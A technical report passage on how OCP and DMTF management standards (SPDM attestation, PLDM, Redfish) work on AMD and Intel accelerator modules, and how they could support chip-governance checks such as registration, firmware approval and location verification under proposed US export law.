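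The attestation specification requires the measurements to cover everything that affects the device's security, including code and configuration. If someone turns on a debug function that affects security, the measurements must reflect it. They must leave out data that changes often and doesn't affect security, because otherwise every reading would differ from the reference.

### How far the OCP texts require attestation

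| Feature | OAM r2.0 v0.75 (draft) | Management Interfaces v0.5 | Attestation v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for attestation | Recommended | Required by its accelerator profile | Required for conforming devices |
| Minimum SPDM version | Not stated | 1.1 in the profile, 1.2.1 in the overview | 1.2 |
| Signed reply to a challenge | Not stated | Required | Required |
| Signed measurements | Not stated | Required | Recommended |
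| Fresh measurements | Not stated | Required | Required |
| Commands to install certificates | Not stated | Listed under SPDM 1.2, which is itself only recommended | Required |
| Encrypted sessions | Not stated | Not in the command list | Not in the command list |

The OAM draft is the weakest of the three. It calls cryptographic verification of a device and its firmware "critical" but only recommends that modules support attestation, so a module without it could comply. For details, the draft refers to version 1.0 of the attestation specification, from November 2020. The Open Compute Project added the SPDM profile in version 1.1, three months after the OAM draft. The final r2.0 v1.0 text might be stricter.

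Version 0.5 of the Management Interfaces is much more specific. Its "OCP Attestation SPDM Profile for Accelerators" requires all the messages in the exchange above, and measurements must be signed and fresh. The random number shows only that the signature is new. Without the freshness requirement, a chip could put a new signature on hashes that it calculated at its last reset.

The profile is in the chapter on PCIe cards, although its wording refers to accelerators in general. A rule for OAMs would be better if it cited the profile by name, because version 0.5 may not apply the profile to every module on a UBB. The minimum SPDM version is also unclear, as the table shows. A device that supports only SPDM 1.1 would meet the profile's stated minimum but might lack the commands for installing certificates.

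OCP always intended to move the profile into the attestation specification, and version 1.1 of that specification includes a general form of it for all devices. The general form sets a higher minimum SPDM version but has a weaker signature rule, under which measurements "should" be signed. It also requires devices to supply their evidence in one of two standard formats. OCP has a separate profile for one of these, a signed token, so that a verifier would not need a new decoder for each vendor.

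A page of the Open Compute Project (OCP) security group lists version 1.0 among its documents but 1.1 among its works in progress. OCP has moved the text of 1.1 to GitHub, where it can still be edited, so a rule should cite a dated copy. Other projects already treat 1.1 as a working standard. The *SPDM* chapter in the documentation for OpenPRoT, an open firmware project, requires implementations to align with version 1.1 and sets SPDM 1.2 as the baseline.

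SPDM can also set up an encrypted session between requester and responder, using messages such as KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH. Neither OCP command list includes these messages. Version 1.1 does name some encryption algorithms that sessions would use, so makers may well support sessions, but a verifier can't assume they do.

Attestation doesn't depend on a session, because a signature reveals any change to the evidence. A session would be more useful for other management traffic, such as PLDM power readings, which have no signatures. SNIA (2022), a storage-industry association, lists protecting the MCTP management path as one purpose of SPDM. But a session protects messages only between its two ends, so if it ended at the UBB controller, that controller could still alter the readings before passing them on.

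### Certificate slots and a second authority

An SPDM device can store up to eight certificate chains in slots numbered 0 to 7, and the requester picks a slot for each request. Slot 0 normally holds the maker's chain. A regulator could in principle fill one of the other slots and use a single root key to check accelerators from every maker, which would remove one of the main differences between vendors.

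An unfinished draft on device identity from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, allows several authorities to endorse the same chip at once. It has data-center operators and their tenants in mind, but the steps would be the same for a regulator:

1. The authority uses GET_CSR to obtain a certificate signing request, which contains one of the chip's public keys.
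2. It checks that the request came from a genuine chip.
3. It signs a certificate for the key and sends it to the chip with SET_CERTIFICATE.
4. In later exchanges, it names its own slot and checks the chain against its own root key.

The second step is difficult because the only signature in the ordinary GET_CSR reply comes from the key that needs the certificate. This proves that somebody has the private key, but not that the key is inside an accelerator. An owner could generate a key pair on a laptop, obtain a certificate for it and then answer every later check with software. OCP's draft closes this gap with a new command, in which the chip signs the whole request, including a random number, with a key that already has a trusted chain. Version 0.5's list does not include the new command.

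The authority has to trust the maker's certificates when it issues its own. If someone stole the maker's certificate key after that, they could create convincing fake chips, but the fakes would lack the authority's certificate. Chips already enrolled would be unaffected.

An authority can also tie its certificate to particular firmware. Some chips derive one of their keys partly from a hash of the first changeable firmware they run, so changing that firmware produces a different key, which no longer matches the certificate. If the operator restores the old firmware, the certificate becomes valid again. This could give a regulator a simple test for one approved version, but every legitimate update to that part of the firmware would require a new certificate.

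The draft does not yet explain who may write to a slot. An owner with write access could erase the regulator's certificate, but the check would then fail visibly because the owner couldn't forge a replacement. A regulator would still need the owner's cooperation, or access to the chip before delivery, to install the certificate.

Version 1.1 of the attestation specification requires every conforming device to store a "device update" public key. The holder of the matching private key can change which firmware-signing keys the device accepts. The first owner normally installs the update key, though a maker can install one and lock it permanently. On a conforming chip without that lock, an owner could approve its own firmware, which the OAM draft neither allows nor rules out. Attestation would still reveal the unfamiliar firmware if the read-only start-up code measured it.

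Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that makers can build into their chips, already has most of these functions. Documentation from the CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project, describes how to install an owner's certificate in slot 2, read it back and attest with it. The alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* reserves slot 0 for the maker's certificate and has the chip release the signing request for it only during manufacturing. Whether any OAM on sale contains Caliptra is not established. The AMD engineer's contribution to OCP's identity draft, which uses Caliptra as an example, is not evidence that AMD's Instinct modules contain it.

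### The UBB controller and the accelerators behind it

A UBB controller can attest to its own firmware, but its signature doesn't verify the eight accelerators on the board. To check the whole board, a verifier needs at least nine sets of evidence, one from the controller and one from each accelerator. The verifier might need more if a module carries more than one accelerator chip.

OCP's attestation specification treats each device as a separate source of evidence. A device between the verifier and an accelerator can act as a bridge, which relays messages but isn't required to evaluate them. In version 0.5, the server's BMC manages attestation through the UBB controller's Redfish interface. The design in OpenBMC's *Redfish SPDM Attestation* would let administrators check devices remotely through Redfish.

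The UBB controller could send the evidence to a remote verifier in two forms. It could pass on each accelerator's signed reply unchanged. It could still delay or withhold the reply, but any alteration would break the signature. Or it could check the accelerators itself and report that all eight passed. This is convenient for an operator with thousands of servers, but the verifier would be relying on the controller's checks. Evidence of the controller's own firmware would help only if the verifier also trusted that firmware to check the accelerators correctly.

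If the controller chooses the random number, it can mislead a remote verifier without altering the accelerator's reply. It could save a valid reply and send it a month later, and the verifier could not tell if the accelerator had run different firmware since. The verifier should therefore choose the random number itself and check that the signed reply includes it.

The attestation specification also allows the platform to check an accelerator over the sideband before the accelerator starts work, by holding PERST# active until the check is complete. The OAM texts do not specify whether a module responds in that state. Version 1.1 of the attestation specification recommends that devices be able to report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power, even with the main data link in reset, but OCP expects that some older designs will not meet this recommendation.

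OCP lets the platform decide whether to repair, isolate, disable or admit a device that fails a check. It also doesn't specify who may request attestation. An operator can decide both matters for its own machines, but a rule that involved an outside verifier would have to specify them.

### What a valid response does not prove

A valid response does not show where the accelerator is. The accelerator would sign the same evidence in any country, and a controller could forward a challenge over the internet to a chip somewhere else. Timing the reply could put an upper bound on the chip's distance, but neither version 0.5 nor the attestation specification includes timing in the exchange.

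The measurements also don't identify the workload. They cover firmware and security settings, but the host loads the AI model and its training programs later, as data. An accelerator with approved firmware would give the same measurements whether it was training a large model, serving a chatbot or sitting idle.

Signed firmware can have flaws, too. If an attacker exploits a bug after start-up without changing the measured code, the hashes will still match the references. A more serious bug might expose the attestation key, letting the attacker sign any measurements. Once somebody discovered the problem, the verifier would have to stop accepting that firmware version, or even that key.

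Attestation helps protect against a stolen firmware-signing key. Malicious firmware signed with that key would pass secure boot, but its hash would not be on the verifier's list. Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats* lists attestation, secure boot, and signature checks during updates as defenses against unauthorized firmware.

Each response also applies only to the time of the exchange. An operator could pass a check and then restart the accelerator with other firmware, if secure boot accepted it. OCP recommends that devices be able to respond at any time during normal operation, so a verifier could repeat the check at unpredictable intervals. The attestation specification allows, but does not require, a permanent counter that goes up at every secure start. Two signed responses with the same count would be good evidence that the chip had not restarted between them. A higher count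 would not prove that anyone had switched the firmware, because some devices restart when they change power states.

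## How closely do AMD, Intel and other makers follow the common specifications?

AMD and Intel both use parts of the common management path, but their public documents cover different parts of it. AMD's Instinct boards follow it most clearly between the server's BMC and the UBB, where they use Redfish. Intel documents PLDM between a controller and each Gaudi 3 module. A search of both companies' public documents found no description of SPDM on either product line.

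The products may still support it, since much of the detailed documentation is restricted. For example, Intel keeps its specification for out-of-band management of Gaudi 3 in a document store for customers.

### AMD's Instinct boards

AMD puts its own controller, the Satellite Management Controller (SMC), on the UBB. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* has photographs of it from MI300X and MI325X systems. It is a small card that slides out after a few screws are removed. The chip under its heatsink is apparently an ASPEED AST2600, which many server makers use as a BMC. The card manages only the UBB, and the server has its own BMC. Sathappan and colleagues describe the same two-controller arrangement. ServeTheHome also found an SMC on the MI350 board.

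AMD (2024) lists some of the SMC's Redfish addresses in its November release notes for MI300X firmware. Each module has a record at /redfish/v1/Chassis/OAM_X, where X runs from 0 to 7, and the board's event log is under /Systems/UBB. The module names match those in the diagram in version 0.5 of OCP's *GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*. AMD also added two event messages of its own, one sent when a GPU has reset itself and one sent when it is working again. A program written only for the standard messages could store these events but would not identify them as a reset.

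The SMC runs OpenBMC. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes two flaws in how the MI300X's SMC checked Redfish commands. An attacker with privileges on the controller could delete files or crash its services. Firmware bundle 24.12 fixed both flaws on the affected Supermicro server. A server's owner normally already has the privileges needed to exploit such flaws, although operators often regard them as moderate because an attacker must gain those privileges first.

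Redfish stops at the SMC, and the public evidence on how the SMC communicates with the GPU is less clear. In July 2025, AMD (2025) fixed a fault in which module sensors got stuck. The SMC now switches to a second interface if the main one for reading a GPU's temperature fails. In May 2026, AMD (2026) stopped the SMC from reporting a false temperature event with the message that "TSI and RMI interfaces have failed", which are probably the same two interfaces. AMD has sideband interfaces with similar names on its server processors, so TSI and RMI are probably its own designs.

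An MI300X may well also support PLDM or IPMI, as the OAM r2.0 v0.75 draft requires, but AMD's release notes do not establish this. AMD (2025) does describe PLDM one level higher in the management chain, in a November 2025 fix for MI355X servers whose BMCs use it to reach the SMC.

Some of AMD's other fixes corrected records that had the right form but the wrong content. Before July 2025, one type of decoded error record on the MI300X always listed module 0, whichever module was at fault. Until October 2025, in-band and out-of-band temperature readings could differ for the regulator that powers the MI350X's memory (AMD, 2025). A conformance tool that checks only a record's form would probably miss both errors.

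### How AMD packages firmware

AMD releases firmware for the whole board as one numbered bundle. The MI300X bundle of May 2026 has parts for:

- the root of trust
- the GPU's main firmware image, which AMD calls the IFWI
- the SMC
- two programmable logic chips, one for the SMC and one for the UBB
- the retimers, which are chips that clean up fast signals on long connections
- "remote management"
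- the voltage regulators

The board therefore has several firmware versions. The bundle lists two versions each for the root of trust, the SMC, the UBB's logic chip and the regulators, and five for the retimers, which in theory allows 80 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5). Far fewer probably occur, because some versions are likely tied to particular suppliers' parts. Anyone verifying the whole board, and not just the GPUs, would still need to know which combinations AMD considers normal.

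The SMC installs the firmware bundle. The November 2024 notes describe a rare failure in which a main image update did not complete. AMD's fix makes the SMC finish writing the image, regulator settings and remote management firmware before it switches the power off and on. The SMC also sends Redfish events during an update. AMD doesn't specify in the notes whether the bundle is a PLDM package. AMD (2024) refers readers to a separate firmware update guide for the installation steps.

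The July 2026 guide to amdfwflash, AMD's in-band update tool, covers the MI350 series but not the MI300X or MI325X. A search found no public in-band utility for the MI300X, although the OAM r2.0 v0.75 draft requires one.

AMD has some form of rollback protection on the MI350X. The October 2025 release added a warning for when the SMC blocks a move to an older bundle, but AMD doesn't say what triggers the block. The bundle also contains a component with fields named CustomerID, SecurityVersion and SigningKeyID. The security version was 0 in both October 2025 and May 2026, while the signing key number went from 0 to 20 (AMD, 2026). These names would fit rollback protection and a change of signing key, but AMD doesn't explain them. The customer field may mean AMD can prepare different settings for different buyers, which would be useful for a rule that applied to only some of them.

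The best public sign of attestation on an Instinct board is in a bug report. Some MI355X systems showed "EROT certificates" as invalid in response to Redfish requests. EROT presumably stands for "external root of trust", a separate security chip. AMD said that the system's default date was before the certificates became valid, and that correcting the date solved the problem. A remote verifier could avoid this error by checking the dates against its own clock.

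The MI355X therefore has certificates that an operator can see through Redfish. The notes don't show whether these certificates identify the GPUs or just the SMC, or whether a verifier could send a random number and get signed firmware measurements back.

### Intel's Gaudi 3

The Gaudi 3 module has the main management connections from the OAM pin list. Intel (2025) describes the SMBus port as the BMC's interface for control and monitoring, and also lists the second I2C port, JTAG and a serial port. According to Supermicro's *Gaudi3 OAM Key Hardware*, the module has 16 MB of flash memory for firmware, as well as sensors for temperature, voltage and current. Rewriting all 16 MB over SMBus at a 1 MHz clock would take less than three minutes.

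Intel's public documents mention two CPLDs (small programmable logic chips) on the Gaudi 3 UBB, but no controller like AMD's SMC. The Redfish records in Intel's data model therefore probably come from the server's own BMC. This arrangement fits the OAM texts but not version 0.5 of the management interfaces.

In Intel's example, a comment labels the serial number as the board's, so it identifies the module rather than the chip. The page also calls the chassis "system" in the address but "System.Embedded.1" in the sample reply, which suggests that the address varies between servers.

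Intel publishes less about Gaudi 3's telemetry. It refers readers to a restricted sheet for the PLDM definitions. Intel's *hl_smi_async Tool* describes a program that collects and logs telemetry in-band, but the explanation of the data is in another restricted document.

#### Switching off network ports

The clearest public example of controlling an OAM through standard messages is a function that switches off Gaudi 3's network ports. Each module has 24 Ethernet ports. Some connect the eight modules to each other, and the rest lead out of the server. According to Intel's *Disable/Enable External NICs*, the BMC can read and change which ports are on through an "effecter", PLDM's term for a setting that a controller can change.

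The setting is a 32-bit number in which each of the lowest 24 bits stands for one port, with 1 for on and 0 for off. To cut module 0 off from the outside, Intel gives this value:

0000 0000 1100 1101 1111 1111 1111 1111

Counting from the right, the zeros among the lowest 24 bits turn off ports 18, 21 and 22, leaving the other 21 on. Intel's values for the other seven modules also turn off three ports each, though not always the same three. With these settings, the eight accelerators could still exchange data with each other at full speed, but they could not use their own ports to join a larger cluster. They might still reach other servers through the host's network connection, which this setting does not affect.

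The function has limits that would probably bother a regulator, though not an operator. The BMC can change the setting only before the module's main software starts, and the next power cycle turns every port back on. Gaudi 2 stores its setting in permanent memory, so it survives a power cycle, but Intel's instructions for that chip use Intel's own tool instead of the PLDM effecter.

The commands are standard PLDM, but the value they carry is a row of on-off bits. PLDM has no unit for this, so Intel defined one. A BMC written for any vendor's modules could send the command, but its code would not specify which bit controls which port.

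#### Updates and secure firmware

Intel provides both update routes that the OAM r2.0 v0.75 draft requires. An administrator can unload the driver and run the hl-fw-loader tool on the host, or the BMC can update the module over PLDM. Intel's *Firmware Upgrade* describes a lock that blocks in-band updates until the next power cycle but leaves the PLDM route open. Intel's *Firmware Update Tool* states that hl-fw-loader can also run on a BMC, where it reaches the module over I2C.

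Whether the PLDM route works depends partly on the server. In its guide to Secure Boot, which makes the host load only signed drivers, Intel warns that hl-fw-loader stops working once Secure Boot is on and that firmware must then come from the BMC. But Intel tells administrators not to turn on Secure Boot in systems that use IPMI and direct I2C, because those systems have no out-of-band updates. The same type of module could therefore accept PLDM updates in one server and have no out-of-band update route in another, so a rule that applied only to the module would not guarantee a working route.

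Gaudi 3 ships with secure firmware checks enabled and has a command to raise the lowest security version it accepts. Intel says the chip cannot be downgraded to earlier firmware afterwards. Raising the minimum is a separate step from updating the firmware, and the minimum in Intel's sample output is 0, so an operator could install a new release and still go back to an older one. PLDM's delay command can leave the same gap. On Gaudi 2, the BMC also has to switch on power to the one-time memory before the host can raise the minimum.

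The module's recovery firmware has its own version and update procedure. Intel says that administrators can update it when necessary and that some cards have none. A Gaudi 3 could therefore run a new main image and still hold an older recovery image. Intel doesn't specify on its public pages whether the security minimum applies to both.

The module also has a CPLD with its own signed firmware. Intel's *HL-325 In-Band (IB) CPLD Programming* gives three ways to update it: over JTAG from the BMC, over PLDM, or from the host. Intel lists three update files, and the right one depends on the type of CPLD, its current version and whether it uses a development or production key. A verifier's list of approved firmware would have to include the CPLD's firmware and allow for these differences.

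#### Attestation on Gaudi 2

A search found no public description of attestation for Gaudi 3, but the Linux driver contains one for Gaudi 2. Liberman's *habanalabs/gaudi2* adds a command that lets a program on the host send the chip a random number and get back a signed report of how the chip started. The report includes a signature, a public key, a certificate for that key and the contents of the registers that record each stage of start-up. This gives a verifier most of what it would get from SPDM.

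However, the format is Intel's own, and the request goes through the host's driver instead of the BMC. The random number is also only 32 bits long, compared with 256 in SPDM, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values. An owner who had saved a million signed reports with different numbers would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of already holding the answer to a new request, and the risk would grow over many checks.

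### What AMD documents for its Alveo cards

AMD publishes much more about managing its Alveo cards than its Instinct modules. Alveo cards are PCIe cards, not OAMs, so their documentation doesn't show how an Instinct module works, but it does show AMD moving from its own protocol to the common ones.

A 2023 AMD table has ten listings, from the U200 to the V70, for cards that support telemetry through both standard PLDM and AMD's own I2C protocol over the same SMBus connection. AMD keeps its own protocol for servers whose BMCs don't accept MCTP and PLDM. Each protocol has its own address on the bus, so a BMC can use the one it supports. The U30 also uses AMD's protocol for firmware updates and measurements.

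On paper, the MA35D, a video-processing card, follows the common specifications more closely than any other product in this comparison. It drops AMD's own protocol and adds PLDM firmware updates and SPDM 1.1. According to AMD's *PMCI Support*, it is also the only Alveo card on which a BMC can change settings through PLDM.

The MA35D's SPDM support lacks features that a verifier needs. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* lists five supported commands, none of which retrieves a certificate, and states that the card supports neither signatures nor the challenge. The card returns hashes of ten firmware images, including the backup copies, but because the hashes are unsigned, a controller that relayed them could replace any of them without detection. The MA35D would therefore fail OCP's accelerator profile, even though it meets the profile's stated minimum of SPDM 1.1 and would pass a rule that required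 only "support for SPDM".

The page is also inconsistent about the card's hash function, giving SHA-384 in the negotiation but SHA3-384 for the measurements. The two functions produce different hashes of the same length, so a verifier that used SHA-384 as negotiated would wrongly reject genuine firmware. This may just be a documentation error.

### China's 2023 design guide

Public evidence from China is more limited. The 2023 guide to open-acceleration servers uses OAM 1.5, but its official standing is unclear because the summary by Architects' Tech Alliance does not name the publisher and a search did not find the original.

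According to the summary, the system should provide information about its parts, access to the accelerators' registers, firmware updates and out-of-band monitoring of voltage, power, temperature and memory errors. The BMC should also detect a card that has dropped out. PLDM could provide all of this except register access. The summary doesn't name a protocol or mention attestation or signed firmware, but a short summary might easily leave those out.

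We also found no public management manual from a Chinese OAM maker, so we don't know whether Chinese accelerators use the same messages as AMD's or Intel's.

### The products compared

In this table, "documented" means a public document describes the feature, and "partly" means a public document mentions it but leaves out important details. A product marked "not found" may still have the feature.

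| Product | Telemetry | Control | Update | Attestation | Vendor extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | Documented: Redfish at the SMC | Partly: restart commands | Partly: bundle through the SMC | Not found | Documented: AMD's reset events |
| AMD MI325X | Partly: has an SMC | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X | Documented: Redfish at the SMC | Not found | Partly: bundle and in-band tool | Partly: certificates on the MI355X | Partly: unexplained key and customer fields |
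| Intel Gaudi 3 | Partly: Redfish model, restricted PLDM sheet | Documented: network ports over PLDM | Documented: PLDM and in-band tool | Not found | Documented: unit for the port setting |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | Partly: in-band tool | Documented: network ports | Documented: in-band tool | Documented: signed report through the driver | Documented: report format |
| Servers under China's 2023 guide | Partly: list of readings | Partly: register access | Partly: function listed | Not found | Not found |
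| AMD Alveo MA35D (PCIe card) | Documented: PLDM | Documented: PLDM | Documented: PLDM | Documented: SPDM 1.1, unsigned | Not found |
| Other AMD Alveo cards (PCIe) | Documented: PLDM and AMD's protocol | Not found | Partly: U30 only | Partly: U30 measurements | Documented: AMD's I2C protocol |

Only the Alveo cards have a complete public list of supported messages. For the OAMs, a buyer would have to get the restricted documents or test the hardware.

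### One program for two makers' boards

A program that manages one server with eight MI350X modules and another with eight Gaudi 3 modules can use the same code for both to log in, request Redfish records and read the replies. The servers first differ in how the program has to find the accelerators.

1. **Finding the modules.** On the AMD server, the program looks for chassis records named OAM_0 to OAM_7. On the Intel server, it reads a list of assemblies under the main chassis. Version 1.0.0 of OCP's baseline profile includes both types of record, so supporting both layouts is a modest amount of work.
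2. **Reading events.** Shared code can download the logs. The program needs a separate list of messages to recognize AMD's resets, and presumably another for Intel's events.
3. **Installing firmware.** AMD's bundle covers both the modules and the UBB. On Gaudi 3, the program needs separate files for the module's main firmware, its recovery firmware and its CPLD. Intel's *Firmware Upgrade and Platform Level Components* leaves the UBB's CPLDs and retimers to the server maker, so the program needs code for each make of server as well. Supermicro's *Redfish 5.0* (2025), for example, has separate procedures for those two parts.
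4. **Changing settings.** The program needs Intel's table of bits to switch off Gaudi 3's external ports. It also needs a BMC that can send the command, because Intel's page describes a PLDM message and no Redfish setting for it.

The server's BMC can also cause differences between machines with the same accelerators. On one MI350X server, the BMC redirects Redfish requests to the SMC. Until MiTAC Computing fixed the problem in *G8825Z5_MI350X_BMC_v5.01*, the BMC dropped part of each request that contained query parameters, which programs use to ask for only some of the data. As a result, even a correct program could have received the wrong records.

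Attestation is the function for which AMD and Intel boards can share the least code. A program may be able to read certificates through Redfish on AMD's MI355X, but on Gaudi 2 it would have to run on the host and decode Intel's own report. OpenBMC's design for SPDM would put each device's identity and measurements into two standard Redfish records, ComponentIntegrity and TrustedComponent. If both makers filled these in, the same code could collect evidence from either board. However, neither record is among the 24 types in the baseline profile, so a UBB controller can pass the profile without offering them.

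## Which governance checks could these channels carry?

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed at least five kinds of check that could apply to OAMs: registering each chip, confirming its firmware, verifying its location, reporting its use, and enforcing a limit or an expiring license. Standard messages already cover much of registration and firmware confirmation. Verifying location needs a faster path than the SMBus port, reporting use needs a signed counter that the OCP texts don't define, and enforcing a license needs new firmware inside the accelerator.

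Most of these ideas come from research on hardware-enabled governance, meaning rules that a chip or its server helps to verify or enforce. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that such rules could build on security features AI chips already have. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, examines licenses that a chip needs to keep working. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, describes a secure processor beside the accelerator, with rules that can change after the sale.

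The channels suggested below are inferences from the OCP and DMTF specifications and should not be credited to these researchers. It is unclear whether any of them proposes using an OAM, a UBB or a BMC.

### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), a US bill, would turn some of these ideas into a legal duty. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the bill to the annual defense package. The bill was not yet law at that point, but Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century.

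The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the method and give it up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, which defines a "chip security mechanism" as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and includes periodic on-site audits and inventories. Both a firmware check over an OAM's sideband and an auditor's annual count of modules would fit this definition.

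Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations, inspections and location signals from the chip among the options. A company attestation is presumably a written statement by the firm, unrelated to the cryptographic attestation in SPDM.

The March text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. On a plain reading, the rule would not cover an MI300X already abroad while it stayed with its owner. That would exclude many deployed OAMs, for which an existing management channel would be most useful. Eastland reports that the bills changed little before Scott's approval, but the final text could still differ on this point.

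Two related measures concern who may buy or rent chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defense package, would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make it permanent.

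### Chip registration

A register would match each accelerator to a buyer, a site and an export license. SPDM already has the messages for checking a chip against such a register, and the process could work like this:

1. At the factory, the maker records the chip's public identity key next to the module's serial number.
2. The exporter adds the buyer, the address and the license.
3. After installation, the verifier sends each module a fresh random number and matches the signed replies to the register.
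4. The verifier repeats this at intervals, and the owner reports any sales or failures.

The first step, matching each module's key to its serial number, has to happen at the factory. The serial number in the PLDM inventory record is unsigned, so an outsider has no reliable way to make the match once the module has left. For modules already sold, the maker would need to have kept a record of which key belongs to which serial number.

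Suppose a license covers 1,024 modules on 128 boards, and only 1,000 different keys respond. The other 24 modules could be broken, in a storeroom or in another country. The register wouldn't show which, but an inspector would have 24 modules to look for instead of 1,024 to count. Rehman's main criticism of the bill is that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner with advance notice could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Remote checks at random times would make this harder, because the modules would have to keep responding between visits.

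People can also report what a register misses. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on the bill at the time of that report.

The register's size would not be a problem. Licensing records show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped by then. At 4 kB per certificate chain, a register of that many chips would take about 3.5 GB, which fits on a phone. Keeping the register up to date would take more effort than storing it, since a buyer's legal status can change suddenly. On 23 November, for example, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what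 US firms may sell them.

The SPDM exchange would be the same for every vendor that supports it, but each vendor would have its own root key. The main gap is that the Open Compute Project's OAM r2.0 v0.75 draft only recommends attestation. Without attestation, a register would have to rely on serial numbers. These might expose a careless smuggler, for instance if the same number turned up in two data centers, but they would not stop an owner who shipped a module abroad and programmed the BMC to keep reporting its number.

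### Approved firmware

The firmware check matters partly because other checks depend on it. A usage counter or a license check would be part of the accelerator's firmware, so a verifier could trust it only after confirming which firmware was running. The firmware check would use PLDM for updates and SPDM for signed measurements.

The verifier would also need some control over when attestation happens. Blocker and colleagues note in version 0.5 of the OCP management interfaces that attestation can happen repeatedly, "at the discretion of the management controller". This suits an operator, who runs that controller, but an outside verifier would need a rule requiring the operator to pass on its requests when they arrive.

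Somebody would have to maintain a list of approved measurements for every product and decide how quickly to retire old entries. If a maker fixed a serious flaw and the verifier removed the old version from the list that day, any operator still running it would fail the next check. If the verifier allowed 60 days, operators could test the update first, but an owner could use the flaw during that time. How long to allow is more a policy question than an engineering one, and the r2.0 v0.75 draft doesn't address it.

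A rule could require the same SPDM profile and grace period from all vendors, but the list would differ for each product and would be longest for boards with many separately updated parts, such as AMD's. A simpler rule could set a minimum security revision for each product, as long as the module included that number in its signed evidence.

### Location

A location check depends on how fast signals can travel. The verifier sends a random number from a server in a known place, the accelerator signs it, and the verifier times the reply. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be up to 100 km from the server for each millisecond of round trip. A reply after 5 ms would put the chip within about 500 km of the server. A strict limit would allow 150 km per millisecond, because radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast as light in fiber.

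An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would need the chip's private key or a way to speed up some step in the exchange.

SPDM's challenge could serve as the timed message. With the strongest algorithms that version 0.5 lists, the reply has a 132-byte signature, a 32-byte random number, up to two 64-byte hashes and a few bytes of headers, or about 300 bytes in all. On a 1 MHz SMBus port, which carries about 97 kB/s, that takes 300 ÷ 97,000 seconds, or 3.1 ms. The bus alone therefore widens the possible radius by about 300 km, before the chip has spent any time on the signature. Slower clocks make this much worse:

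| SMBus clock | Time for a 300-byte reply | Added radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 3.1 ms | 310 km |
| 400 kHz | 7.7 ms | 770 km |
| 100 kHz | 31 ms | 3,100 km |

Suppose the verifier has a server in Singapore and wants to confirm that a board licensed for use there has not gone to China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the whole exchange must take less than 20 ms. The network and signature figures below are assumptions.

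1. The message spends 2 ms on the network, both ways combined.
2. The request takes 0.4 ms on a 1 MHz bus.
3. The accelerator takes 10 ms to sign.
4. The reply takes 3.1 ms on the bus.

The total is 15.5 ms, which gives a radius of 1,550 km and excludes Hainan. If signing took 20 ms instead, the radius would be 2,550 km, too large for the check to be useful. With the original signing time and a 100 kHz bus, it would be about 4,700 km.

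These totals also leave out the time the BMC and the UBB controller take to handle the request. Handling that took 50 ms would add 5,000 km. The verifier could subtract known delays, but only those the owner can't shorten. An owner who normally ran the bus at 100 kHz could switch it to 1 MHz for the test and save about 28 ms on the reply, enough to hide 2,800 km of distance. The verifier would therefore have to base its allowance on the fastest bus speed and the fastest signature the module can achieve.

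The PCIe link is a better choice for this check than the out-of-band route. The chip's signature protects the reply on either route, so bypassing the host adds little security. It also adds a lot of delay, whereas PCIe can move 300 bytes in microseconds. A program on the host could pass the challenge to the accelerator through its driver, if the maker's driver and firmware supported that.

Even the SMBus port could be usable with a different exchange, which cryptographers call distance bounding. The accelerator first picks a secret random value and sends the verifier a hash of it. The verifier then sends a 16-byte random value, and the accelerator immediately returns that value combined with its secret. The verifier times only this step, so the accelerator can then take as long as it needs to reveal the secret and sign a record of the exchange. In OCP's vendor-defined message format, each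 timed message would occupy about 33 bytes on the bus. Together, the two messages would take 0.6 ms at 1 MHz and add 60 km to the distance bound instead of 300. The controllers would still have to relay them quickly, and every maker would have to add the exchange to its firmware.

#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product for location checks, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes it as a monitoring service with an agent, a small program that customers install on their GPU servers. The agent therefore works in-band. It collects read-only telemetry and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, with cryptographic attestation for the last two.

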